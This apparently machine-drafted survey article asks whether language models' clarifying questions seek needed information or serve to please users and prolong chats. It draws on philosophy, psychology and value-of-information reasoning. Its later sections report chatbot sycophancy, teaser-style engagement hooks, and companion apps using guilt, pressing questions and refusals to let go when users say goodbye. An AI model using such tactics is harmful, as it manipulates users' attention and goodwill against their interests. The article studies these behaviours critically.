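# Clarifying questions as ingratiation in language models, and how to tell them from genuine information seeking

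## What a clarifying question is, and when its answer matters

A clarifying question is one that a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) asks a user, ostensibly because it needs the answer to respond well. Suppose a user types "When does the train to Springfield leave?" The United States has many towns of that name, so a model might ask "Which Springfield?" It might also ask "Are you looking forward to the trip?" Many users would answer either question, but only the name of the town can change which timetable the model should consult. The question about the trip may make the user feel noticed and more inclined to keep talking.

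People who study and build language models disagree about why models ask the questions they do. Some hold that models ask too little, and guess when a question would have spared the user a wrong answer. Others hold that many of their questions serve to please users or keep them in the conversation. A third view is that a question can help the user even when the model doesn't need the answer, for instance by making the user think. Little published research tests these views against each other. All of them depend on distinguishing questions whose answers matter from those whose answers don't, and the tools for that come from the philosophy of language, social psychology and decision theory.

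### Sincere questions and other questions

Philosophers of language treat asking as an action performed with words, like promising or ordering. On the standard view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* illustrates with John Searle's 1969 work, asking is a form of requesting. A request is sincere when the speaker wants the thing requested, so a sincere question requires a speaker who wants the answer. In the ordinary case, which *On asking* (Flamini, 2026) takes from Searle, the speaker wants the answer in order to find something out.

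The asker should also not know the answer. *One Kind of Asking* (Whitcomb, 2017) defends this rule for at least one type of asking, and illustrates it with a speaker who sincerely wonders aloud, "Am I the only omniscient being?" The question is odd because an omniscient being would already know the answer. *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions* (Gaszczyk, 2023) gives a more everyday example, "I know it is snowing, but is it snowing?", which sounds absurd. It also notes that people who find out the asker already knew the answer can fairly object that there was no reason to ask.

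Many everyday questions break one condition or the other. Someone who opens the curtains on another wet morning and says "will it ever stop raining" is asking rhetorically and wants no reply. A teacher who asks when Caesar crossed the Rubicon already knows the date and wants to learn whether the pupil does. Gaszczyk treats such examination questions as a separate kind of act, with the rule that the asker must have access to the answer but must not yet know "officially" whether the other person does. A quiz host reading from a card meets that rule without knowing any of the answers. In small talk, a person who asks a colleague "How are you?" usually doesn't know the answer, but may not want it either. Gaszczyk counts it as insincere to ask "How is your mother?" with no interest in how she is.

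Ordinary speakers do not draw these lines very firmly. Flamini reports a survey by the philosopher Lani Watson in which roughly five or six thousand people judged whether a question had occurred in each of several scenes. When a woman named Sarah wanted to know how many countries there are and asked her colleagues, 95% said yes. When a teacher asked a pupil how many pencils were left on the table, 84% said yes. Only 38% saw a question when Sarah muttered "how are you" to a colleague she disliked, and 35% when she complained about the rain. In another scene, Sarah tried to show up the same colleague at a staff meeting by asking what he thought of a suggestion in the minutes, which she knew he had not read. She had no use for his answer as information, yet 62% said that she had asked a question.

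Watson argues that a question is an act of seeking information, and that people can use such an act for other ends, such as embarrassing a colleague. Flamini objects that the same reasoning would make the grudging "how are you" an act of seeking information too, which most respondents denied. He proposes instead that an utterance is a real question only if it aims to get the other person to answer. His objection seems sound, but his test is of limited use for the train example. "Are you looking forward to the trip?" passes easily because the speaker wants an answer to keep the conversation going, even if it makes no difference what the answer is.

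These conditions don't transfer directly to a language model, because they concern what the asker knows and wants, and people disagree about whether a model knows or wants anything. Two checks avoid that dispute. To replace the condition that the asker lacks the answer, one can check whether the conversation so far, and anything else the model has to go on, leaves the point open. To replace the condition that the asker wants the answer, one can check whether the answer changes what the model does next. A ticket machine that displays "Single or return?" asks a genuine question by this standard, because the traveller's choice determines which ticket it prints, though nobody thinks the machine is curious. "Genuine" here describes what a question does and implies nothing about a model's feelings.

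### Ingratiation, sycophancy and training

The question about the trip resembles small talk, which often has a purpose. One such purpose is ingratiation, social psychologists' term for behaviour aimed at getting a particular person to like you. Edward Jones's 1964 book *Ingratiation* set the terms for the subject. According to Vonk's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Ingratiation*, Jones held that people typically want to be liked as a means to something else, such as a loan, a date or a better grade. That is why salespeople ingratiate so much, and why the stock example is a subordinate flattering a superior.

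*Ingratiation as a political tactic*, an article on office politics, lists four common tactics: praising the other person, doing favours, agreeing with the other person's opinions, and presenting oneself favourably. Vonk's longer list begins with showing interest, by paying attention and asking questions, so asking questions is a recognised way for people to get others to like them.

On this account, no behaviour is ingratiating in itself. Helping a friend study for an examination is ingratiation if the helper does it with the friend's car in mind, and kindness otherwise. An observer cannot tell which from the help alone, or tell from its words alone whether a question is ingratiating. Ingratiation also needs no conscious scheme. Vonk writes that people often ingratiate themselves without noticing, and that the target tends not to notice either, though bystanders do. Jones described a kind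 of collusion in which one party gets what he is after, the other enjoys the flattery, and neither has much reason to look closely. If that holds for people talking to chatbots, a user's sense that a question was "just friendly" is weak evidence about why the chatbot asked it.

Motives are hard to establish even in people, so the definition for models again has to rest on function. A question is ingratiating when its effect on the user's goodwill explains why the model asks it, and the use of its answer does not. A model with no inner life could ask such questions, provided that something in its history favoured questions that users liked.

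Preference training is the obvious candidate. After a model has learned to produce fluent text, its developer typically collects pairs of replies to the same message and asks people which reply they prefer. Usually, a second model learns from these choices to predict what people would prefer, and the developer then adjusts the language model in many small steps so that replies with high predicted scores become more likely. Some methods skip the second model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs. Both approaches strengthen whatever features led people to prefer a reply, including features that no developer had in mind. If people tend to prefer replies that end with a friendly question, which would need evidence to establish, this training would make such questions more common.

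Researchers have studied sycophancy, a related product of training, much more closely. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) describes its typical forms as endorsing a user's mistake and offering unearned praise, and distinguishes it from warmth. Its example is a user who believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A model that agrees with the belief to comfort the user is sycophantic, while a model that lectures on physics and ignores the humiliation is merely cold. A good reply is accurate about the earth's shape and kind about the humiliation.

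Ingratiating questions don't fit this scheme well. "Are you looking forward to the trip?" asserts nothing, so it cannot flatter a false belief or misstate a fact, and a benchmark that checks for wrong answers would not flag it. If it does any harm, it does so by taking up the user's time and attention, or by giving the impression that the model needs to know the answer. Such a question is sycophantic only if it works against the user's interests, and many will be harmless.

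### The value of an answer

Decision theory can measure how much an answer matters. The idea goes back to Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984). Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee, and asked how large a fee would be worth paying. His answer was the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it.

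For a question $q$ that a model might put to a user, with possible answers $a$ and possible replies $r$, the same quantity is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(r)\mid a\big]\Big] - \max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(r)\big].$$

$U(r)$ is how well the reply serves the user. The right-hand term is the expected value of the best reply the model could give now. The left-hand term is the average expected value of the best reply after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. Asking is worthwhile only if the difference outweighs the drawbacks of asking, which include the user's effort to read the question and type a response.

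Suppose, for illustration, that the user in the train example could mean either of two Springfields, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question deducts 0.1. If the model replies at once, its best option is to assume the more likely town, which scores 0.6 on average. If it first asks "Which Springfield?", it can give the right time for whichever town the user names, which scores 1 before the deduction. The user's answer is therefore worth 0.4, and asking leaves the user better off by 0.3 after the deduction. The answer to "Are you looking forward to the trip?" doesn't change the odds on the two towns, so the model's best reply is still the guess that scores 0.6. That answer is worth 0, and asking for it leaves the user worse off by 0.1.

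Small changes in the situation can change these figures considerably. If the odds were 0.95 to 0.05, perhaps because the user had mentioned living in Illinois, "Which Springfield?" would be worth only 0.05 and the model should just answer. That question would also be worth 0.05 if one reply could give the times for both towns and the extra line of reading lowered the reply's value only to 0.95. Chat can sometimes be worth something too. A user might respond to the question about the trip with "Yes, I've always wanted to see Lincoln's house", which points to Springfield, Illinois. If one response in ten revealed the town this way, the question about the trip would be worth a tenth of 0.4, or 0.04, which is still too little to justify asking it.

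*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether the user can correct a mistake also matters. Suppose that a user who gets the wrong timetable will notice, and that pointing it out lowers the value of the exchange by 0.1. Guessing first is then worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.4, an average of 0.96, which is better than the 0.9 for asking first. Guessing would be much worse than asking if the user did not notice the mistake and went to the station at the wrong time.

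Howard's example shows that the value of an answer can differ greatly from the amount of uncertainty it removes. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost (anything from 0 to 1) or what the lowest rival bid will be (anything from 0 to 2). The best bid brings an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the cost in advance would add 1/96 to that. Learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, although its range is only twice as wide, because the company can act on that knowledge far more effectively. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains. The values of separate answers need not add up in the train example either. If the user has also left the day open between two equally likely days, and only the right town on the right day is any use, then learning the town alone is worth 0.2, the day alone 0.3, and both together 0.7.

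Howard contrasted his measure with Claude Shannon's older one, which depends only on probabilities. He noted that by Shannon's measure, losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely. The same problem arises in the train example. Doubt between two towns at 0.6 and 0.4 is about 0.97 bits, while doubt about whether the user is looking forward to the trip is a full bit if yes and no are equally likely. A model that chose questions by how much uncertainty they remove about the user in general would ask about the trip first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize methods that select questions by expected information gain because they can give a high score to a question whose answer has no bearing on the task. Their rule is to ask only when the expected value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds that of acting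 at once. (They use "value of information" for the expected value after the answer, before subtracting anything, but this doesn't change the decision.) These quantities are much harder to estimate for a real model in open conversation than in a two-town example.

The value of a question depends on whose goal $U$ measures, and the figures above use the user's. If $U$ measured the goal of a business that earns more from longer conversations, the value of the question about the trip might be high enough to justify asking it. The user's goal can also vary. Someone who opens a chatbot late at night for companionship may want to talk about the trip more than about the timetable, and then the answer to "Are you looking forward to it?" does affect which reply is best.

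A question can both inform and please. "Are you off to see the Lincoln sites in Illinois?" separates the two towns about as well as "Which Springfield?" does, and it also shows interest in the traveller. A question with a high value of information may therefore still be asked partly because it pleases. A value of zero does not prove ingratiation, since a model may ask a useless question because it has misjudged what it needs, or because the human conversations in its training data are full of such questions.

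## The view that models ask too few questions

Much of the research on clarifying questions treats the main fault as guessing what the user left out instead of asking. If that is right, ingratiating questions are a minor worry, because they take up only a few seconds, while a wrong guess about which Springfield the user means can make the user miss a train.

If this view is right, a model that asks more questions will usually serve its users better, and suspicion of questions will do harm by making models that already guess too much guess even more.

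### Recognising ambiguity without asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how models respond to ambiguous questions with how well they recognize the ambiguity. It used 1,000 short factual questions from AmbigQA, which labels 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

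The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family in three settings. In the first, the models had to answer each question, and the researchers scored their accuracy. In the second, the models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous, using a prompt that explained ambiguity. In the third, the models responded freely, and another model, GPT-5 nano, classified whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The researchers ran the tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question.

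Without the passages, nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. GPT-4 recognised 15%. When asked to answer the same questions, the models asked for clarification in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. These figures overstate how often they asked instead of answering, because the judge also counted clarifying questions attached to an answer.

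The retrieved passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. With the passages, eight of the ten models asked for clarification less often on ambiguous questions, and the other two had hardly asked even without them. Six of the ten also became worse at recognising ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable, whether or not they settle what the user meant.

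| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

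The second column of figures weakens the claim that models can recognize when clarification is needed. Qwen2.5-14B labeled 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished the two. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did distinguish them, though they also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more often than any other model, and did so slightly more often for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones.

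An ambiguous question also doesn't always need a clarifying question. A reply to "Who played Annie?" can list all three actresses. The judge's categories don't distinguish that reply from one that names a single actress and ignores the others. Models still recognise ambiguity far more often than they ask about it, but some unknown share of that gap consists of sensible answers.

### How often people ask

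One way to judge whether a model asks too few questions is to compare it with people. In linguistics, grounding is what people do in conversation to establish that they have understood each other. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which a person was teaching English, giving emotional support or persuading someone to donate to charity. At each of that person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far, had it write the next message, and compared the result with the person's own message. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain an act of grounding.

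They counted clarifications, which clear up something already said, separately from follow-up questions, which ask for more information. In emotional support, humans asked for clarification in about 3% of their messages and the model never did. In teaching, humans did so in 3.8% of their messages and the model in 0.6%. Humans also asked far more follow-up questions than the model in emotional support (28% against 11%), but only slightly more in teaching (12.0% against 11.6%).

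Some of the missing questions would have kept the conversation going rather than sought needed information. The researchers examined a sample of places where a human supporter had used a grounding act and the model had not. Follow-up questions seeking more information made up 27% of the omissions, and follow-up questions that kept the conversation going made up another 13%. The researchers counted it as a fault when the model left out the second kind, though a study of ingratiation might well fault a model for asking them.

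A 2025 successor by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, examined logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users sought or gave clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2%. Users also asked nearly sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the models did. But these ratios compare users with assistants, who have different jobs. In a third set of conversations, in which a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in 2% of turns.

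What people did next in the logs supports the view better. Users corrected the models in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for users talking to a human assistant. Many people also gave up and started again. Among ChatGPT users with several sessions, about one session in ten repeated or reworded a request from the previous half hour. The tasks differed between the sets of conversations, so missing questions can't explain all of this, but many of the models' guesses were evidently wrong.

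The same researchers then built a benchmark called Rifts from 1,740 opening requests. They trained a model to forecast, from the first message alone, whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or build on the reply, and selected the requests with the most confident forecasts. The models tested on Rifts scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected by chance. These models behaved correctly on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on 2% of those that supposedly needed one. However, the second group includes "What causes tailbone pain?", and a general answer to that would help many people.

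People often guess too. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues from a building game in which an "architect" who can see the target structure instructs a "builder" who can't. The dialogues contain 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "that" or "the red end". The researchers found a clarifying question near only one of them. Builders generally acted on a guess, and then often asked "like that?"

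The human builders' failure to ask about vague phrases was usually harmless, because many of these phrases were remarks such as "that's perfect", where nothing depended on what "that" was. In a few cases, though, builders had to redo work. One misunderstood "the previous one" and placed blocks in the wrong position. Another thought "the same thing on the other side" was clear enough and later had to make extensive revisions. Given the same instructions, a language model asked which of two readings the architect meant. The largest model tested, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, asked a relevant question about 5 of the 16 phrases that referred ambiguously to objects in the game, while the human builders had asked about none.

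That result can't show that models ask more than people by default, because the prompt told the model playing the builder that it *must* include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear. The human builders' habit of building first and then asking "like that?" is more informative. It is a good policy when a wrong block can be removed in a moment, for the reason Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave about correctable mistakes. The human rate of asking is therefore a poor target for a model whose mistakes are serious or hard to see.

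### Whether recent models still ask too little

Most of the models in these studies are now old. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked information needed for a good answer. The paper tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were recent but no longer their developers' newest when it appeared in November. The models asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the incomplete requests, and larger models did not clearly ask more than smaller ones.

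Other tests have produced similar results. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that ten models tended to answer too soon, and that their decisions got worse as conversations went on. In programming, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions than the tasks required.

Under-asking has persisted across several generations of models. Getting a model to ask is only part of the remedy, because its questions must also be relevant and answerable. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice to laypeople in China, instructed models to ask about an essential detail missing from the user's account. In 26% of consultations, even the best performer, Claude Opus 5, failed to produce a relevant and answerable question in two attempts.

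### Whether more questions serve users better

The simplest way to get more questions is to request them in the prompt, but the results are discouraging. When Shaikh and colleagues tried this in 2023, the share of GPT-3.5's emotional support messages with follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, one and a half times the rate of human supporters. The model asked few clarifying questions, and their placement matched people's no better than chance. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

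Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, tested the prediction more directly. Their benchmark gives a model an ambiguous request and hides which of several meanings the user intends. The model may ask a simulated user up to five rounds of questions before it answers. It scores 1 for finding the right meaning, minus penalties for the length of its own text and for problems such as irrelevant or redundant questions.

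On factual questions, K2-V2 almost never asked for clarification and found the right meaning 39% of the time. Most of the other models asked between one and two questions on average and succeeded in 64% to 84% of cases. Llama 4 Scout asked almost twice as many questions as GPT-4.1, but both succeeded about 79% of the time. K2 Think V2 asked about four and succeeded in 74% of cases. It also had by far the worst score, but mainly because it produced so much text. The models differ in ability, so these figures don't isolate the effect of asking, but they fit the idea that the first good question helps a lot and the third or fourth very little.

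The prediction was less accurate in product search. The three models tested each asked between two and three questions before recommending a product. On the benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick scored about as well as a baseline that answered immediately, and the other two scored worse.

How well an assistant serves users also depends on what they do with its answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed those preferences in its recommendation. These people were more satisfied and accepted 76% of correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group.

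The researchers had also planted mistakes in two of every three recommendations, such as a two-week wait for installation when the user needed it within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and spent 55 seconds reading a recommendation instead of 81. They were most likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. All the questions were useful by design, but they still made people less careful, an effect that satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown.

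### Questions before and after an answer

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions asked before an answer, when the user's reply could still improve it. Complaints about questions meant to please mostly concern those asked afterwards, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a checklist?" or "What are you most excited about?" *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, includes a category called "engagement hooks", which covers teasers for future content, invitations to come back and personal-sounding closing lines after a purely factual request. A model could end every reply with one of these and still score close to zero for clarifying questions on Su and Cardie's measure. A finding that models ask too few questions before answering is therefore almost no evidence about whether they ask too many afterwards.

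A question's position doesn't show its purpose. The builder's "like that?" comes after the work and is a real check on it, while "Are you looking forward to the trip?" would be no more useful before the timetable than after it. Position does affect how much a question inconveniences the user, because a question beforehand delays the answer, whereas the user can ignore one that comes afterwards.

A model can fail in both directions in the same conversation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined chatbots' replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts and kept refusing suggestions to seek help elsewhere. All but the three chatbots that pressed this suggestion longest offered to continue the conversation in 82.5% to 100% of their replies. These offers aren't evidence of ingratiation, since it may be right to keep talking to someone in danger.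 But only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what stood in the way of getting it, though the answer could have changed the chatbots' advice.

A milder case comes from *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of research interviews conducted by a model. Acknowledgements and restatements, often with praise such as "Those are great examples", made up 34% of the model's turns, while questions that explored an answer more deeply made up 5%.

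If the two faults can occur together, discouraging one kind of question need not discourage the other, and the view's second prediction looks doubtful. Zhang and colleagues propose a training method that compares several possible questions at each point in a practice conversation, rewards those that bring out missing information, and penalises those that bring out nothing new. The resulting model drew out missing information on more than 88% of vague requests and did not ask needlessly when the request was complete, so penalising useless questions did not make it guess. The researchers could identify useless questions only because they had created the vague requests by deleting details from complete ones, and so had a list of what was missing. Developers have no such list for ordinary conversations, and a cruder penalty could still discourage useful questions, as proponents of this view fear.

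## The view that many model questions serve to please the user or prolong the conversation

If a model gives a user a train time and then asks whether they are looking forward to the trip, the answer is unlikely to help it with the request. Critics infer that models ask such questions because of their effect on the user. They can cite experiments in which being asked questions made people like the asker, and point out that chatbots ask similar questions.

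### Questions and liking among people

Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017), in *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, paired strangers for fifteen minutes of anonymous instant messaging and told them to get to know each other. In each of 199 pairs, they secretly told one person to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. The frequent askers asked about ten on average and the infrequent askers about four. The partners, who didn't know about these instructions, then rated how much they liked the person they had talked to. Frequent askers averaged 5.79 and infrequent askers 5.31, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. In a second experiment, with 169 pairs recruited online, both partners received such instructions, and frequent askers were again liked more, averaging 6.02 to the infrequent askers' 5.79.

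The extra questions made the askers better liked but didn't clearly teach them anything. After the first experiment's chats, everyone guessed how much their partner enjoyed activities such as cooking and reading. Frequent askers guessed slightly better than infrequent ones, but the difference could easily have been chance. Among people without instructions, those who asked more did guess better. Huang and colleagues suggest that having to think up questions distracted the instructed askers from the answers. Frequent askers also didn't expect their partners to like them more. A question can evidently please someone even if the asker learns little from it and doesn't realize it pleases them, and critics suspect that models' questions work in much the same way.

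Follow-up questions, which ask about something the other person has just said, seem to please people more than other questions do. They were the most common type when research assistants sorted the questions from both experiments. For example, one participant wrote "I'm planning a trip to Canada", and the partner asked "Have you ever been there before?" By contrast, when another participant mentioned working at a dry cleaner's, the partner changed the subject and asked about hobbies. Only the rate of follow-up questions predicted how much people liked the asker. However, the researchers had not assigned the types at random, so people who ask many follow-up questions may be better company in other ways. "Are you looking forward to the trip?" is a follow-up question because it invites the user to say more about a journey they mentioned.

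Huang and colleagues also had 612 other people each read a transcript from the second experiment and rate both partners. These readers liked frequent askers no better than infrequent ones, and slightly preferred people whose partners had asked them a lot. In the published paper, Huang and colleagues argue that partners like frequent askers because people like someone who is attentive to them personally. In an earlier draft, they proposed instead that people enjoy talking about themselves and give the asker the credit. Either explanation would account for the readers' indifference. The result matters for chatbot research, much of which relies on people or models judging finished transcripts. Such judges may see nothing appealing in a question that the user enjoyed.

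### The dispute over the speed dates

Huang and colleagues also analysed recordings of 110 speed daters, who each had 15 to 19 four-minute dates. People who asked more follow-up questions received more offers of a second date. A difference of 8% in the rate of follow-up questions was associated with about one extra offer in twenty dates.

Kluger and Malloy (2019), in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, reanalysed these dates with a statistical model that separates a person's general habits, what their partner draws out, and what is particular to the pair. They attributed about a third of the variation in question-asking to the asker's habits and another third to the particular pair. They also found that people's scores for follow-up questions and for changes of topic were largely interchangeable, which would mean follow-up questions have no special role. At least for men, asking more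 questions tended to go with fewer offers of a second date. They added that wanting a second date is not the same as liking someone.

The original researchers replied in *It helps to ask* (2019) that the reanalysis tested the wrong variables and made choices unsuited to the data. They also accused Kluger and Malloy of ignoring results from all three studies that contradicted the criticisms.

This dispute concerns the speed-dating data, which is the weakest part of the evidence. Even in the original analysis, the link between follow-up questions and second dates was no longer distinguishable from zero once the researchers accounted for some daters being more popular with everyone. Whichever side is right about the statistical model, the speed-dating data can't show that a given person would do better by asking more questions. The chat experiments, which Kluger and Malloy's reanalysis did not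 cover, are better evidence that questions cause liking, because the researchers randomly assigned who would ask many questions. The evidence that follow-up questions are especially appealing is weaker, since it is correlational in both settings.

The experiments have also passed an audit of their data. Francesca Gino is one of the paper's five authors. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators reported who had handled the data in their joint papers, the other four said she had not been involved in collecting this paper's data. In November 2023, Yeomans announced an independent audit to rule out fraud by any of the five. According to *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* (2025), the audit found several minor reporting errors, but the substantive result of every hypothesis test stayed the same. An audit of this kind can't show which statistical model suits the speed-dating data.

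### Questions that flatter

People expect questions in friendly getting-to-know-you chats. Office politics is a closer precedent for questions asked to gain an advantage. For *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom*, Stern and Westphal (2010) interviewed 42 directors of large American firms to find forms of flattery and agreement that colleagues are unlikely to see through. They then surveyed managers and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies about their behaviour towards colleagues.

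One of these forms is flattery disguised as a request for advice. Mays (2010), describing the research for Northwestern University's Kellogg School, gives the example "How were you able to close that deal so successfully?" The question presupposes the success, so it compliments the listener indirectly, even if the speaker doesn't need the answer. A chatbot could flatter a would-be novelist in the same way by asking "How did you come up with such a striking opening?"

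Managers and directors who used this subtler kind of ingratiation were more likely to gain seats on other companies' boards, in part because colleagues were more likely to recommend them. Stern and Westphal argue that subtle flattery doesn't make its target suspect a motive. Their result combines several subtle tactics, so it doesn't show how much asking for advice achieves by itself. The draft by Huang and colleagues describes a more specific 2015 finding by Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer that people rated someone who sought their advice as more competent, while outside observers did not. This matches the transcript readers' indifference.

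Questions can also backfire. In *Boomerasking*, Yeomans and Wood Brooks (2025) studied people who ask a question, let the other person answer and then answer it themselves, as when "How was your weekend?" leads to "Mine was amazing!" These askers believe they make a good impression. Their partners find them insincere and prefer people who talk about themselves without asking first, because an asker who doesn't follow up on the answer seems uninterested in it. If users judge chatbots in the same way, a question meant to please will work best when the next reply responds warmly to the answer. So if a model says that a trip to Lincoln's house sounds wonderful, that is poor evidence that it needed to know about the trip.

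### Similar questions from chatbots

Journalists and critics have described chatbot questions that resemble these human ones. NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers* excerpts an article in *The Atlantic* by Lila Shroff, who asked for headache tips and got a reply that ended by prodding her to continue. After she looked through the profiles of 20 AI characters on Instagram, all 20 messaged her, and one asked "Miss me?" Grosser's *New Paper on ChatGPT’s “Praise/Prompt Envelope” and How It Keeps You Talking* describes a pattern he and Søren Pold identified in ChatGPT's replies, in which it affirms users and then nudges them to go on. Grosser and Pold think the pattern is designed to keep people talking, but that is a critic's interpretation of the interface. These accounts show that the pattern existed before 2026, but they don't measure how common it was.

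OpenAI later acknowledged a related habit. On 16 March 2026, it announced in its *Model Release Notes* a change to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models then in ChatGPT, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". OpenAI did not explain the change or say how often the model had used such phrases. Thirteen days earlier, it had updated the same model to cut, among other things, "unnecessary dead ends" that interrupt a conversation. Training a model to avoid dead ends might well produce more teasers, though OpenAI does not make this connection in the release notes.

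The most careful measurements come from companion apps, whose chatbots act as a friend or romantic partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the chatbots in six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses from each app and looked for attempts to keep the user from leaving.

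In five of the apps, 37.4% of responses contained such an attempt. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Asking questions to press the user for a response made up about a fifth of the attempts, or roughly 7 in every 100 farewells in those five apps.

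The researchers then tested whether these tactics work. They had 1,161 people talk for fifteen minutes to a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then choose a farewell to send. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

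| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further time, in seconds | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
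| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. The promise of "one more thing" had by far the largest effect, increasing the number of messages by 1.3 standard deviations. The complaint about not getting an answer, which was the experiment's version of pressing with questions, had about half that effect.

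After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of "one more thing". Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, probably because angry people sent a short protest and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. A further experiment with 1,160 people found the same for "one more thing", which raised curiosity and left enjoyment unchanged. That reply worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

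De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. More than 40% of people still replied politely, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

Critics claim that questions please users and that they prolong conversations, but these experiments support only the second claim. A line that keeps people talking out of curiosity or irritation isn't ingratiating, because its success doesn't depend on goodwill. The complaint about not getting an answer even made readers more inclined to abandon the app. The evidence that questions please people still comes from conversations between humans whose only purpose was to get acquainted. Someone who wants a train time may not welcome the same interest.

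### Offers, teasers and clarifying questions

None of the lines in the farewell experiments was a clarifying question, because the user had not asked for anything and Jessie didn't present any of the lines as necessary for a good answer. Most of what Shroff and OpenAI describe doesn't meet the definition either, so evidence about it does little to explain why a model asks a clarifying question such as "Which Springfield?"

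These lines also differ in how much the user's reply affects what the model does next. "Would you like me to turn this into a checklist?" is an offer, and the reply determines whether the model writes one. Suppose that one user in five wants a checklist and gains 0.3 from it, while the others each lose 0.1 in time spent reading it. Adding a checklist to every reply would leave users worse off by 0.02 on average. Offering one would bring an average gain of 0.06, or 0.04 if every user loses 0.02 by reading the offer.

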